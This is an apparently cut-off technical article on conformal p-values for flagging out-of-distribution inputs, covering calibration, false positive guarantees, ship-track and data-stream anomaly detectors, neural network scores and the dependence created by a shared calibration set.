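# Conformal p-values for flagging individual out-of-distribution inputs

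## What a conformal p-value says about one input

A conformal p-value is a number between 0 and 1 that ranks a new input to a machine-learning system against a set of inputs known to be normal. A small value means that the new input looks more unusual than nearly all of them. The technique belongs to conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that attach guaranteed error rates to the outputs of any model. It makes few assumptions. The user chooses what share of normal inputs the system may flag by mistake, and the method keeps to that share without needing a description of what normal data look like. Its main use here is out-of-distribution detection, which means noticing when an input comes from a different source than the data a model was built for. Without a separate check, a classifier trained on chest X-rays from one hospital will return a diagnosis for a scan from an unfamiliar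 machine, or even for a photograph of a cat.

Most out-of-distribution checks compute a score for each input and compare it with a threshold (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*). The score can be as simple as the negative of the classifier's highest class probability, which is higher for less confident predictions. It can also be the distance between the input and its nearest training example, measured in some layer of the network. In both cases, a higher score means a more unusual input.

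A score ranks inputs but has no natural unit. A distance of 14 may be ordinary in one network and extraordinary in another, so an engineer cannot choose a threshold from the number alone. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) observes that practitioners often pick the threshold by intuition or by looking at plots, and then cannot say how often it will flag normal observations. Novello and colleagues assign the design of scores to research on out-of-distribution detection and their interpretation to conformal prediction.

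### From a score to a p-value

A conformal p-value is used to test the null hypothesis that a new input comes from the same distribution as the normal examples. The input is an inlier if this hypothesis is true and an out-of-distribution input, or outlier, if it is false. Many papers call an outlier an "anomaly" or "novelty". A false positive is an inlier that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the probability that the system flags an inlier.

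A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For a single input, it would be the probability that a new inlier scores at least as high. If we knew the distribution of inlier scores, we could calculate this probability directly, and for a continuous score, flagging every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less would flag exactly 5% of inliers.

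Nobody knows that distribution. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start from this ideal p-value and replace the unknown distribution with a sample from it. Their method requires three separate datasets. The developer fits the detector on the training data. The calibration set contains n other examples known to be normal, which are kept out of training and used only to rank the scores of new inputs. The test data are the inputs that arrive once the system is in use.

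Keeping the calibration examples separate from the training data matters because a detector tends to give low scores to the examples it was fitted to, which would make a normal new input look unusual by comparison. A detector fixed before it scores the calibration examples treats them and a new inlier alike. Because the detector doesn't change, a team can also add the method to a model already in service. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that this requires only a held-out set of normal inputs and no retraining.

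Write s₁, …, sₙ for the calibration scores and s for the score of the test input. The split conformal p-value ("split" because of the divided data) is

p = (1 + the number of calibration scores sᵢ with sᵢ ≥ s) / (n + 1).

The user fixes a level t in advance, say 0.05, and flags the input if p ≤ t. Suppose there are 99 calibration scores and two are at least as high as the test score. Then p = (1 + 2)/(99 + 1) = 3/100, so the user flags this input at t = 0.05 but not at t = 0.01.

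Here a high score always means an unusual input, but some papers use the opposite convention, so readers need to check which one a paper follows. Bates and colleagues let low scores mean unusual, so their formula counts the calibration scores at or below the test score. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) also treats small scores as signs of an outlier. Reversing the sign of every score turns one convention into the other. The two are easy to mix up. Novello and colleagues define high scores as out-of-distribution but print the count from the low-score convention, and that formula, taken literally, would give the strangest inputs the largest p-values.

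### Why the false positive rate stays below the chosen level

The proof assumes only exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker assumption, because draws without replacement from a finite pool are also exchangeable even though they depend on one another. Successive sensor readings usually aren't exchangeable, because their order carries information.

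Suppose that the test input is an inlier and that it and the n calibration examples are exchangeable. The detector applies the same fixed function to each of them, so the n + 1 scores are exchangeable too. If no two scores are equal, the number of calibration scores above s, plus one, is the rank of s among all n + 1 scores, counting from the highest, and the p-value is that rank divided by n + 1.

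Exchangeability makes every position equally likely for the test score: first place has probability 1/(n + 1), and so does last place. The p-value is at most t exactly when the position is at most t(n + 1). If k is the largest whole number that does not exceed t(n + 1), there are k such positions, and so

P(p ≤ t) = k/(n + 1) ≤ t.

With 99 calibration scores and t = 0.05, five of the hundred positions lead to a flag, and an inlier lands in one of them with probability exactly 5%. At t = 0.055, the same five positions lead to a flag, so the true false-positive rate is still 5%, slightly below the nominal 5.5%. With n calibration scores, this gap is always smaller than 1/(n + 1), so little of the error rate the user allows goes unused.

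Classical rank tests rely on the same fact about ranks, and *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) reviews the connection. The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the data distribution, works for any n, and does not require the detector to be accurate. A detector that returned random numbers would still satisfy the bound, flagging about 5% of inliers and about 5% of out-of-distribution inputs.

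The "+1" is there because the test score is itself one of the n + 1 scores being ranked, but software often omits it. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, worked out how omitting it changes the false positive rate in closely related tests, which compare one statistic with n simulated ones. If p is just the fraction of simulated values at least as high as the observed one, the false positive rate at level t becomes (m + 1)/(n + 1), where m is the largest whole number not above tn. For n = 20 and t = 0.05 this is 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly double the intended 5%. The rate also never falls below 1/(n + 1), however strict the level. With 99 calibration scores, one inlier in a hundred would outscore them all, receive a p-value of zero, and be flagged at any threshold. In the paper's example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each, about 30 genes get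 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene has any real effect.

The plain fraction is an unbiased estimate of the ideal p-value, the chance that a fresh inlier would score as high, but it gives an invalid test. The correction makes the test valid. It also biases the estimate upward, as Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) note for the conformal case in *Beyond Validity*. This bias is at most 1/(n + 1), and it compensates for the uncertainty that comes from having only n scores to compare with.

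The bound still holds when scores tie, but ties make the test more conservative. Suppose that, of 99 calibration scores, two are above the test score and three are equal to it. The formula counts all five, so p = 6/100. If the order of the four equal scores were instead chosen at random, the test score would be equally likely to rank third, fourth, fifth or sixth, and over repeated draws its rank would again be uniform over all hundred places. The formula always ranks the test score last among the tied scores, so its p-value is never smaller than the one from random ordering and cannot fall to t or below more often. A detector that gives every input the same score yields p = 1 every time and never flags anything.

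One can also break ties at random by adding a little independent noise to the scores. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) mentions this option and notes that validity does not require it. The noise recovers the exact uniform distribution, but chance then decides some borderline flags.

With n calibration examples, the p-value can never be lower than 1/(n + 1), however strange the input. It reaches this minimum only when the input scores higher than every calibration example, which even a true outlier may fail to do. With 99 calibration examples the minimum is 0.01, so a system set to flag inputs at the 0.001 level will never flag anything. Flagging at that level requires at least 999 examples. The p-value also depends only on how the input's score ranks, so an input that scores just above the highest calibration score and one that scores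 a thousand times higher both receive 1/(n + 1).

The guarantee P(p ≤ t) ≤ t is marginal, meaning that the probability averages over random draws of both the calibration set and the test input. If a team keeps using a single calibration set, its false positive rate may therefore stay somewhat above or below t.

### What a flag does and does not mean

A recent application shows how well the bound can work and how easily a user can misread a flag. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues, 2026) aims to detect computer-generated chest X-rays submitted to a research archive as records of real examinations. The score comes from a simple classifier trained to tell 1,500 genuine images from 1,500 generated ones. The calibration set is 3,000 other genuine images, one per patient, from a collection of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The paper flags an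 image when p is at most 0.05, which means that fewer than 150 calibration images scored at least as high.

The rule flagged 110 of 2,297 new genuine images from the NIH collection, or 4.8%, just under the guaranteed limit. It also flagged 4,677 of 5,000 images from a generator that was not used for the training data. When Shahriyar and colleagues applied the same threshold to genuine X-rays from a different collection, Open-I at Indiana University, it flagged 568 of 957, or 59.4%.

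For someone looking for forgeries, those 568 flags are false alarms, and Shahriyar and colleagues count them as such. They don't contradict the theorem, because it limits flags only among inliers, and an X-ray from Indiana is not a draw from the NIH collection. The null hypothesis was that the image comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, not that it is genuine. A user who wants to test whether an image is genuine needs a calibration set that covers every kind of genuine image the system will receive.

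A flag does not show why the p-value was low. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind it at once, and that a small one does not reveal which of them failed. A low conformal p-value may come from an out-of-distribution input. It may also come from an inlier with an unlucky score, which happens to up to one inlier in twenty at level 0.05, or from a mistake such as calibration examples that leaked into the training data and so received scores that were too low.

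A conformal p-value measures how often an input would rank so high if it were an inlier. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which is the first misreading on Greenland and colleagues' list. A value of 0.03 therefore does not mean that the input has a 3% chance of being normal or a 97% chance of being out-of-distribution. The probability that a flagged input is out-of-distribution also depends on how the detector scores outliers and how common outliers are. When outliers are rare, most flags can fall on inliers even if every p-value is valid.

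A large p-value means only that this score did not set the input apart, not that the input is normal. In the X-ray study, 323 of the 5,000 generated images went unflagged. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A widely used score, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes, was higher for a dog than for an ordinary test image only 53.7% of the time, against 50% by chance. Conformal p-values built on this score would average about 0.46 for dogs and 0.5 for inliers, so nearly all the dogs would pass. Calibration cannot fix this, because it adds no information that the score lacks. Li and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond the choice of score, since a network trained only to separate cats from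 airplanes and trucks has no reason to learn what separates cats from dogs.

Finally, a flag applies to the input, and the model's prediction may still be correct. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the images in a standard test set, and a classifier's accuracy fell from about 94% to 80%. A detector that flagged every brightened image would have been right about the change in distribution, but about four in five of the predictions it rejected would have been correct. When an input belongs to a class the model has no label for, the prediction must be wrong. But models also make mistakes on normal inputs. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector, one that rejects every out-of-distribution input and accepts every normal one, in 18 experiments with unfamiliar classes. In most of them, it still let through more than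 7% of the classifier's errors, all on normal images.

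## Conformal anomaly detectors, from ship tracks to neural networks (from 2003)

Conformal p-values were first used to test whole streams of data, and only later to flag single inputs. Novello and colleagues trace one of the first conformal methods for anomaly detection to 2003 work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues. That work dealt with measuring the evidence against exchangeability, the assumption behind the conformal guarantee, as examples arrive one by one.

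The method works like a betting game. Each new example gets a p-value based on the rank of its score among the scores of all examples so far. If the examples are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each example by f(p), where f is any non-negative function that averages 1 over the interval. With f(p) = 1/(2√p), for example, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, and a p-value of 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. The game is fair under exchangeability, so the capital has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. On a benchmark of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, one betting scheme multiplied its capital by more than 10¹⁸, which rules out exchangeability for practical purposes.

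In *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues continued this line of work, which produces a running measure, called the capital, of how far the data have falsified the exchangeability assumption. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use this measure to decide when to retrain a prediction algorithm. But the capital describes the stream as a whole, so one strange example among thousands barely changes it, and once it has grown, it doesn't show which examples were responsible. Someone who has to decide about a single input needs that input's own p-value.

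### An alarm for ship tracks

Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman of the University of Skövde in Sweden turned the p-value into such an alarm for maritime surveillance. According to the thesis *Anomaly detection in trajectory data for surveillance applications*, a few human analysts watch the 3,000 to 4,000 commercial vessels typically present in the Baltic Sea. An unexpected stop or a departure from the usual route can point to smuggling, hijacking or a coming collision, but such events are rare. Existing detectors had many parameters to tune, often including a hand-set threshold, and could produce large numbers of false alarms.

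Laxhammar and Falkman (2010), in *Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection in streaming vessel data*, brought conformal prediction to this problem. A year later Laxhammar and Falkman (2011), in *Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance*, proposed a detector for whole tracks that learns as new ones arrive. The general algorithm, which they named the conformal anomaly detector, handles each new track in four steps:

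1. Add the new track to the earlier ones, which makes a set of n tracks.
2. Score each of the n tracks by comparing it with the other n − 1.
3. Let p be the share of the n tracks that score at least as high as the new one.
4. Raise an alarm if p is below a level ε chosen in advance.

This procedure needs no separate calibration set because the detector scores every track in the same way, against all the others. Fitting a model to the old tracks alone and then using it to score the new one would give the old tracks an advantage. To keep the scores exchangeable, step 2 has to include the new track among the comparisons when it rescores the old ones.

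Laxhammar and Falkman (2012), in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*, call the resulting false alarm rate "well-calibrated", meaning that over a long run of independent normal tracks, the share that sets off an alarm should settle near ε. This depends on which tracks join the reference set. If every track joins, undetected abnormal tracks become part of what counts as normal. If only unflagged tracks join, the set loses its most unusual normal members, and later normal tracks look more unusual than they are. Having a person label every track would avoid both problems but make the detector unnecessary. As a compromise, they have a person check only the alarms, and they exclude from the reference set only the tracks that this person confirms as abnormal.

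The choice of score determines which anomalies the detector can find. The 2011 detector used the distance from a track to its nearest neighbours, measured by the directed Hausdorff distance. The directed Hausdorff distance from track A to track B is the largest distance from any point of A to its nearest point in B. The two tracks can have different numbers of points, which suits radar and radio data. However, *SHNN-CAD+* (Guo and Bardera, 2018) points out that the measure ignores the order of the points. A car driving the wrong way down a lane therefore looks the same as one driving the right way.

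A score for the whole track can also hide a short deviation. In their 2012 paper, Laxhammar and Falkman slide a window along the track and compare each stretch with similar stretches of other tracks, using the local outlier factor. This factor is the typical density of points around an example's neighbours divided by the density around the example. It is close to 1 inside a cluster and larger outside, so a gap of 200 metres can count as strange in a narrow harbour channel but ordinary on the open sea. The track's score is the highest value over all windows.

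Taking the maximum also lets the system check the p-value after every new position and raise an alarm as soon as it drops below ε. As a ship sails on, the maximum over its windows never decreases, so its p-value against a fixed set of complete tracks never increases. Any alarm during the voyage therefore implies an alarm at the end, and the repeated checks leave the false alarm rate for the complete track at ε.

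### Fixing the score in advance

The full detector recomputes every score for each new input. *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2015) proposed an inductive version that takes less computation. It fits its scoring function once, so each new input needs only one new score. Its output is the split conformal p-value under an older name, except that the set of calibration scores may grow as inputs arrive.

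*Conformal k-NN Anomaly Detector for Univariate Data Streams* (Ishimtsev, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) works out how much computation the detectors need in the worst case. After n training examples, the full detector computes n + t scores for the t-th input. With 1,000 training examples and 10,000 inputs, that adds up to about 60 million scores, and the reference set used for each score grows to nearly 11,000 examples. The inductive detector computes 10,000 scores, each against the same 1,000 examples. It can keep the old scores sorted and find each new score's rank by binary search, which is fast even after a long run.

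The full version is still practical for some scores. Software for nearest-neighbour scores can store the distance between two old tracks, because it doesn't change when a third arrives. Guo and Bardera's full detector, using a straightforward implementation of the Hausdorff distance, took an average of 128 seconds per set of 2,000 tracks. But with a neural network, the full version would have to retrain the network once for every example in the set, and do so again for every new input.

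The inductive version is faster, but it has to divide its data between training and calibration. Adams, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Functional Data with Elastic Distance Metrics*, follow a common practice and use two thirds of the normal examples for training and one third for calibration. With 300 normal examples, that leaves 100 calibration scores, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, compared with 1/301 for the full detector.

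### Alarm rates on ship and vehicle tracks

Guo and Bardera re-ran the full Hausdorff detector on 100 artificial data sets that Laxhammar had made. Each set contains 2,000 tracks of 16 points, and each track has a 1% chance of being abnormal. The detector scored each track by the sum of the distances to its two nearest neighbours. The table gives averages over the 100 sets. The last column, the share of all tracks that set off an alarm, follows from the first two results and the 1% rate of abnormal tracks.

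| Level ε | Abnormal tracks detected | Normal tracks flagged | Alarms that were correct | All tracks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 40.4% | 0.01% | 98.7% | 0.41% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 0.13% | 87.2% | 0.90% |
| 0.02 | 94.6% | 0.98% | 50.2% | 1.92% |

The false alarm rates are far below ε, probably because the detector ran without labels, so abnormal tracks joined the reference set and took up most of its highest ranks. A normal track then had to be stranger than many true anomalies to set off an alarm. In this setting ε limits the share of all tracks that the detector flags, and the last column stays just below it. Laxhammar and Falkman's 2015 paper likewise reports a well-calibrated "alarm rate" on vessel tracks, but the tracks were unlabelled, so nobody could count how many of those alarms were false.

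The results also show why ε is hard to choose. When it matches the true share of anomalies, here 1%, it allows about the right number of alarms. At half that level the detector misses most anomalies, and at twice that level half of its alarms are false. An operator rarely knows the true share, so Guo and Bardera replace ε with the lowest p-value among the tracks that the detector currently treats as normal. This change alone raised detection from 77.5% to 87.2%, while the share of normal tracks flagged stayed at 0.13%. Using an improved distance and rechecking earlier alarms as well raised detection to 89.6%. However, a threshold taken from the data no longer fixes an error rate in advance, so similar results are not guaranteed on the next data set.

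Anomalies can be much harder to detect among real tracks. In a thesis on conformal anomaly detection, Smith used one week of position broadcasts from ships between Portsmouth and the Isle of Wight in July 2012. Smith assumed that the 1,124 tracks of passenger ships, tankers and cargo ships were normal, and added 202 anomalies: 22 flights by search-and-rescue helicopters and 180 random walks that started from a position on a real ship's route. The best score, an estimate of the density of tracks around the new one, reached an AUC of 0.78. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal track, so guessing gives 0.5.

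With the distance to the single nearest neighbour, the AUC was only 0.30, which is worse than guessing. Most of the anomalies lay close together, so a random walk usually had another random walk nearby and didn't look unusual. Using 80 neighbours raised the AUC to 0.76. Without labels, a detector can only detect rarity, and 202 similar anomalies among 1,326 tracks aren't very rare.

An alarm system also operates at false positive rates far below those that account for most of the AUC. Over false positive rates up to 1%, no setting Smith tested detected more than about 5% of the anomalies on average. In simulations, Hennhöfer and Preisach found that two scores with equal AUC can differ by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they detect, because detection depends on the scores of the few most unusual normal examples. Someone choosing a score for a conformal alarm should therefore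 compare detection rates at the intended false positive rate and not rely on the AUC.

### Data streams

Treating separate ship tracks as exchangeable is at least plausible, but readings from one sensor usually aren't exchangeable, and their normal level may drift. Ishimtsev and colleagues designed a detector for such streams. It groups the latest l readings into one vector to capture the shape of the recent signal as well as its level. The score is the average distance from this vector to its k nearest neighbours in an older stretch of the same stream. The detector then ranks the score among the most recent m scores. Both the older stretch and the list of scores move forward with time, so what counts as normal changes with the signal.

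They tested it on the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, a collection of 58 series that includes server loads, industrial sensors and social media activity. The benchmark's scoring rewards early detection and penalises false alarms. A perfect detector scores 100 and one that never raises an alarm scores 0, so a negative score is worse than raising no alarms at all. For comparison, they ran the same nearest-neighbour detector but simply rescaled each score relative to the lowest and highest recent scores.

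With k = 1 and l = 1, the rescaled detector scored −291 and the conformal one 53.8. A rescaled score depends entirely on two extreme values, while a rank uses all the recent scores. The advantage was smaller with k = 27 and l = 19, the setting that took third place in Numenta's 2016 competition, where the conformal version scored −34 against −55. Neither was useful until the team added a rule that silences the detector for a while after each alarm, which raised the scores to 56.8 and 54.9. Numenta's own detector scored 70.1 on this benchmark, but the conformal one did better on a second collection of series from Yahoo, with 64.3 against 41.0.

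These scores don't test whether the p-values keep the false alarm rate at or below a level fixed beforehand, because the benchmark picks the alarm threshold that gives each detector its best result. The theory gives little assurance either. Two successive vectors of 19 readings share 18 of them, so successive scores are strongly dependent, and the detector compares each score with a slightly different stretch of the past. Ishimtsev and colleagues expected the guarantee to hold approximately for independent data and left the effect of dependence for later research.

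### How a neural network supplies the score

For images, text or data from many sensors, distances between raw inputs are little help in detecting anomalies, so the score usually comes from a neural network. Novello and colleagues divide such scores into two groups. Task-based scores reuse what a network has learned for another task, typically classification. Task-agnostic scores come from a model of the inputs alone and need no labels.

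The simplest task-based score uses the classifier's confidence. The last layer produces one number per class. The softmax function raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their sum, giving positive values that add up to 1. The score is minus the largest of these values. For the outputs 5, 1 and 0, the largest softmax value is 0.98 and the score is −0.98. For 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, the largest is 0.40 and the score is −0.40, so the second input ranks as more unusual. Softmax values are usually overconfident as probabilities, but this does not in itself harm a conformal p-value, because only the order of the values matters.

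The Mahalanobis distance looks inside the network. The developer passes the training examples through it and records the activity of one layer as a vector of features for each example. For every class c, the developer computes the mean vector μ_c, and for all classes together the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. A new input with feature vector z then lies at distance

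d_c = √((z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c))

from class c, and its score is the smallest of these distances. The matrix Σ⁻¹ converts each deviation into units of normal variation. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A shift of 5 along the first gives a distance of 5, and the same shift along the second gives 0.5.

Describing each class by a single mean and a shared covariance assumes that its feature vectors form one ellipsoidal cloud. Nearest-neighbour scores avoid that assumption. The score of a new input is the distance from its feature vector to that of the closest training example, or of the k-th closest so that one stray training example can't make an odd input look normal. The system has to store the training examples' feature vectors and search them for every input.

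The common task-agnostic score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. The developer trains it only on normal examples. The score is the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction, summed over all pixels or sensors. Because the network has learned to compress what normal inputs have in common, it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. This is not guaranteed, however, and a plain image with little detail may be easy to rebuild even if no such image occurred in training.

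All these choices must be final before calibration. The class means, covariance and stored neighbours are computed from the training data, and the layer and k must be chosen on that data too. If a team tries ten layers on the calibration set and keeps the one with the lowest scores, it has in effect trained its detector on those examples.

Researchers have also continued to develop scores that don't use neural networks. Adams and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories (2025) study measurements that form a curve, where an outlier may stay within the usual range and differ only in shape. To compare two curves, they first stretch or squeeze the horizontal axis of one until it best matches the other. The remaining difference is the amplitude distance, and the amount of stretching or squeezing gives the phase distance. A late peak then adds to the phase distance, whereas a point-by-point comparison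 would treat it as a missing peak in one place and an extra one in another.

### Network-based alarms in applications

Driving was an early application of the combination. In their account of the field, Adams and colleagues list work by Cai and Koutsoukos, who used the inductive detector to improve control in systems such as autonomous vehicles. Adams and colleagues also list a detector for deep networks by Haroush and colleagues, who presented it as a statistical test and mentioned the conformal interpretation only in passing. By 2022, Kaur and colleagues were proposing conformal p-values for out-of-distribution detection under that name.

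When calibration data and normal inputs come from the same source, the false alarm rate can be close to its target, as it was for the NIH images in the chest X-ray study by Shahriyar and colleagues. The thesis *Comparative anomaly detection in marine vessel traffic patterns using multivessel data analysis* (2025) compares two ways of drawing a region around normal behaviour. The conformal region had 94.8% coverage, compared with 86.5% for an ellipsoid.

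The false-alarm rate can also miss its target for a reason unrelated to the data source. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) studies model predictive control, in which a machine plans its next moves from a forecast of its surroundings. One experiment used Trajectron++, a large neural network that predicts where pedestrians will go. The alarm threshold was the 97th of 100 calibration scores in ascending order. A single new score from the same source exceeds it with probability 4/101, or about 4%. The detector flagged 211 of 230 tracks (91.7%) with altered behaviour meant to represent insurance fraud, but it also flagged 869 of 6,230 normal tracks (13.9%).

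The excess probably comes from the alarm rule. The detector flagged a whole track if the uncertainty at any time step was above the threshold, which gave every track many chances to be flagged. If time steps were independent, four of them would be enough to produce a false alarm rate of 15%. Laxhammar and Falkman's maximum solves this problem. If the developer scores each calibration track by its highest uncertainty, and ranks a new track's highest uncertainty among those scores, the 4% applies to whole tracks. The threshold would rise and the detector would presumably catch fewer of the 230, so the 91.7% is partly due to the looser rule.

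Time order is also a problem in attack detection. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses a network's reconstruction error to detect attacks. The score is the rise in error from one time window to the next, or zero if the error fell, and the threshold is an upper quantile of these rises during a period assumed to be normal. Using the rise makes the alarm less sensitive to slow drift, which would otherwise set it off constantly. But an attack that raises the error and keeps it high produces one high score at the start and low scores afterwards, so a threshold that misses the onset may miss the attack. The paper states the false alarm guarantee only under exchangeability, which successive windows of one process seldom satisfy, and notes that the threshold is not proof that attacks can be distinguished from normal operation.

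### Several scores for one input

No single score detects every out-of-distribution input. Softmax confidence may pick out an ambiguous object but miss a familiar one with a strange texture, while reconstruction error may do the reverse. A developer can compute K different scores for an input, turn each into a p-value with the same calibration examples, and flag the input if any p-value is small.

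Smith's thesis applies a version of this idea to ships, comparing a new track with the tracks of all vessels, the tracks of vessels of the same type, and the same vessel's past tracks. A passenger ferry that starts to move like a naval patrol may look ordinary among all vessels but very odd among ferries. The rule raises an alarm if the smallest of the three p-values is below ε. Each comparison alone has a false alarm rate of up to ε, so a track that is normal in all three respects sets off an alarm with probability up to 3ε.

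The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to compare the smallest p-value with t/K instead of t. The chance that at least one of K events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so for an inlier

P(smallest p ≤ t/K) ≤ K · (t/K) = t.

This holds however strongly the scores depend on one another, and scores from one network usually do. The correction requires more calibration data. With ten scores and t = 0.05, at least one p-value has to be 0.005 or lower, which requires 199 calibration examples, whereas a single score requires only 19 to reach 0.05. A developer can avoid the correction by combining the scores into one before calibration, for example by rescaling each with constants from the training data and taking the largest. The rank of the combined score then gives one p-value with the usual guarantee.

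Combining scores in this way is multiple testing, but all K p-values are used to test one hypothesis, that this input is an inlier, and the error to limit is a false flag on that input. A batch of m inputs has a separate hypothesis for each input. A detector that keeps its 5% limit for each of 10,000 normal inputs will still flag about 500 of them, and someone has to look at each.

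## How a shared calibration set makes p-values dependent (from 2021)

A conformal p-value is valid for one input at a time. But most users score many inputs against the same calibration set, which makes the p-values depend on one another even if the inputs are independent. In a paper that first appeared in 2021, Bates and colleagues pointed out that earlier work on conformal outlier detection had not examined how this dependence affects procedures that use many p-values together.

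The p-values are dependent because they are all computed from the same randomly drawn calibration set. With 99 calibration scores and a level of 0.05, the system flags every input that scores above the fifth-highest calibration score. On average over calibration sets, 5% of inliers do. But one team may draw a calibration set with unusually low scores, so that 8% of inliers exceed the cut-off, while another team may draw a set for which only 3% do. The first team's p-values all tend to be too small, because every test input is compared with the same low scores.

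Once the calibration set is fixed, the cut-off is fixed too, so the p-values of independent inputs are independent. But the first team's false positive rate is then 8%, not 5%. Averaging over calibration sets brings the rate back to 5% but makes the p-values dependent, because a flag on one inlier suggests that the cut-off is low and that the next inlier is more likely to be flagged too. Many standard methods for combining p-values assume both validity and independence, but conformal p-values from a shared calibration set never have both properties at once.

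The betting test for data streams avoids this problem because its comparison set grows with each example. Angelopoulos and colleagues contrast its independent p-values with those from a fixed set. A team could also give each test input its own calibration set, but dividing 10,000 calibration examples among 100 inputs leaves only 100 for each, too few to produce very small p-values.

### The joint distribution of the p-values

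*Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2024) gives the exact joint distribution of the p-values for a batch of m inliers. It follows a Pólya urn model. The urn starts with n + 1 balls, each labelled with a different possible p-value from 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1. Each p-value in the batch is the label of a ball drawn at random, and after each draw the ball goes back with a new ball that has the same label. Repeating this m times gives the p-values for the whole batch. Each draw therefore makes the same p-value more likely on the next draw.

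The n calibration scores cut the number line into n + 1 intervals, and a p-value indicates which interval the test score falls into. The first test score is equally likely to fall into any of them. It then splits its interval in two, making n + 2 intervals, and the extra interval corresponds to the added ball. By exchangeability, the second test score is equally likely to fall into any of these n + 2 intervals, two of which are pieces of the original interval that contains the first score.

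With four calibration examples, the possible p-values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, each with probability 1/5 on the first draw. Suppose the first is 0.2. The urn now holds six balls, two of them labelled 0.2, so the second p-value is 0.2 with probability 2/6 and takes each other value with probability 1/6. The probability that both p-values equal 0.2 is therefore 1/5 × 2/6 = 1/15, compared with 1/25 if they were independent.

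For any particular sequence of m p-values, Gazin and colleagues' formula is

P = [n! / (n + m)!] × c₁! × c₂! × … × cₙ₊₁!,

where cₖ is the number of times that the value k/(n + 1) occurs in the sequence. With n = 4 and m = 3, three p-values of 0.2 have probability 1/35, more than three times the 1/125 under independence. The sequence 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 has probability 1/210, which is less than 1/125.

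The result requires only that all n + m scores are exchangeable and that no two are equal. The p-values depend only on the ranks of the scores, and exchangeability makes every ordering equally likely. Their joint distribution therefore doesn't depend on the type of data or how good the detector is. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, use this fact to simulate the distribution without real data. They draw n + m random numbers between 0 and 1 and treat the first n as calibration scores.

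### Why a correlation of 1/(n + 2) matters

The urn also gives the correlation between two p-values. On the second draw it holds n + 2 balls: the n + 1 original ones and the one added after the first draw. With probability 1/(n + 2) the second draw picks the added ball and copies the first p-value. Otherwise it picks one of the original balls, each equally likely, and the result has nothing to do with the first p-value. The covariance of the two p-values is therefore 1/(n + 2) times the variance of one, and their correlation is

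1/(n + 2).

The order of the test inputs doesn't matter, so every pair of inliers has this correlation. Bates and colleagues obtained the same value by summing over all pairs of ranks. They also showed that applying the same function, such as a logarithm, to both p-values doesn't change the correlation, which also follows from the copying argument.

With 1,000 calibration examples the correlation is about 0.001, which looks negligible. But the variance of a sum contains one term for each p-value and one for each ordered pair, and m p-values form m(m − 1) such pairs. If each term of the sum has variance v, the variance of the whole sum is

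m · v · (1 + (m − 1)/(n + 2)).

With 1,000 calibration examples, the factor in brackets is 1.009 for ten p-values. For 3,000 p-values it is almost 4, so the standard deviation of the sum is about twice what it would be if the p-values were independent.

The number of flags is also a sum, with a 1 for each flagged input and a 0 for each other input. At a 5% limit, about 500 flags are expected among 10,000 normal inputs. If the flags were independent, the standard deviation of their number would be about 22. With 99 shared calibration examples it is about 218, so a team could easily see 300 flags or 700.

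More test inputs don't reduce this uncertainty. Song and colleagues give an exact variance formula for the share of inliers at or below a given p-value, and the variance levels off above zero as m grows with n fixed. In the extreme case of a single calibration example, Gazin and colleagues show that the number of inliers scoring above it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to m. Among 100 inliers, this number falls between 40 and 60 only 21% of the time, compared with about 96% for the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses.

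### Fisher's test and its true error rate

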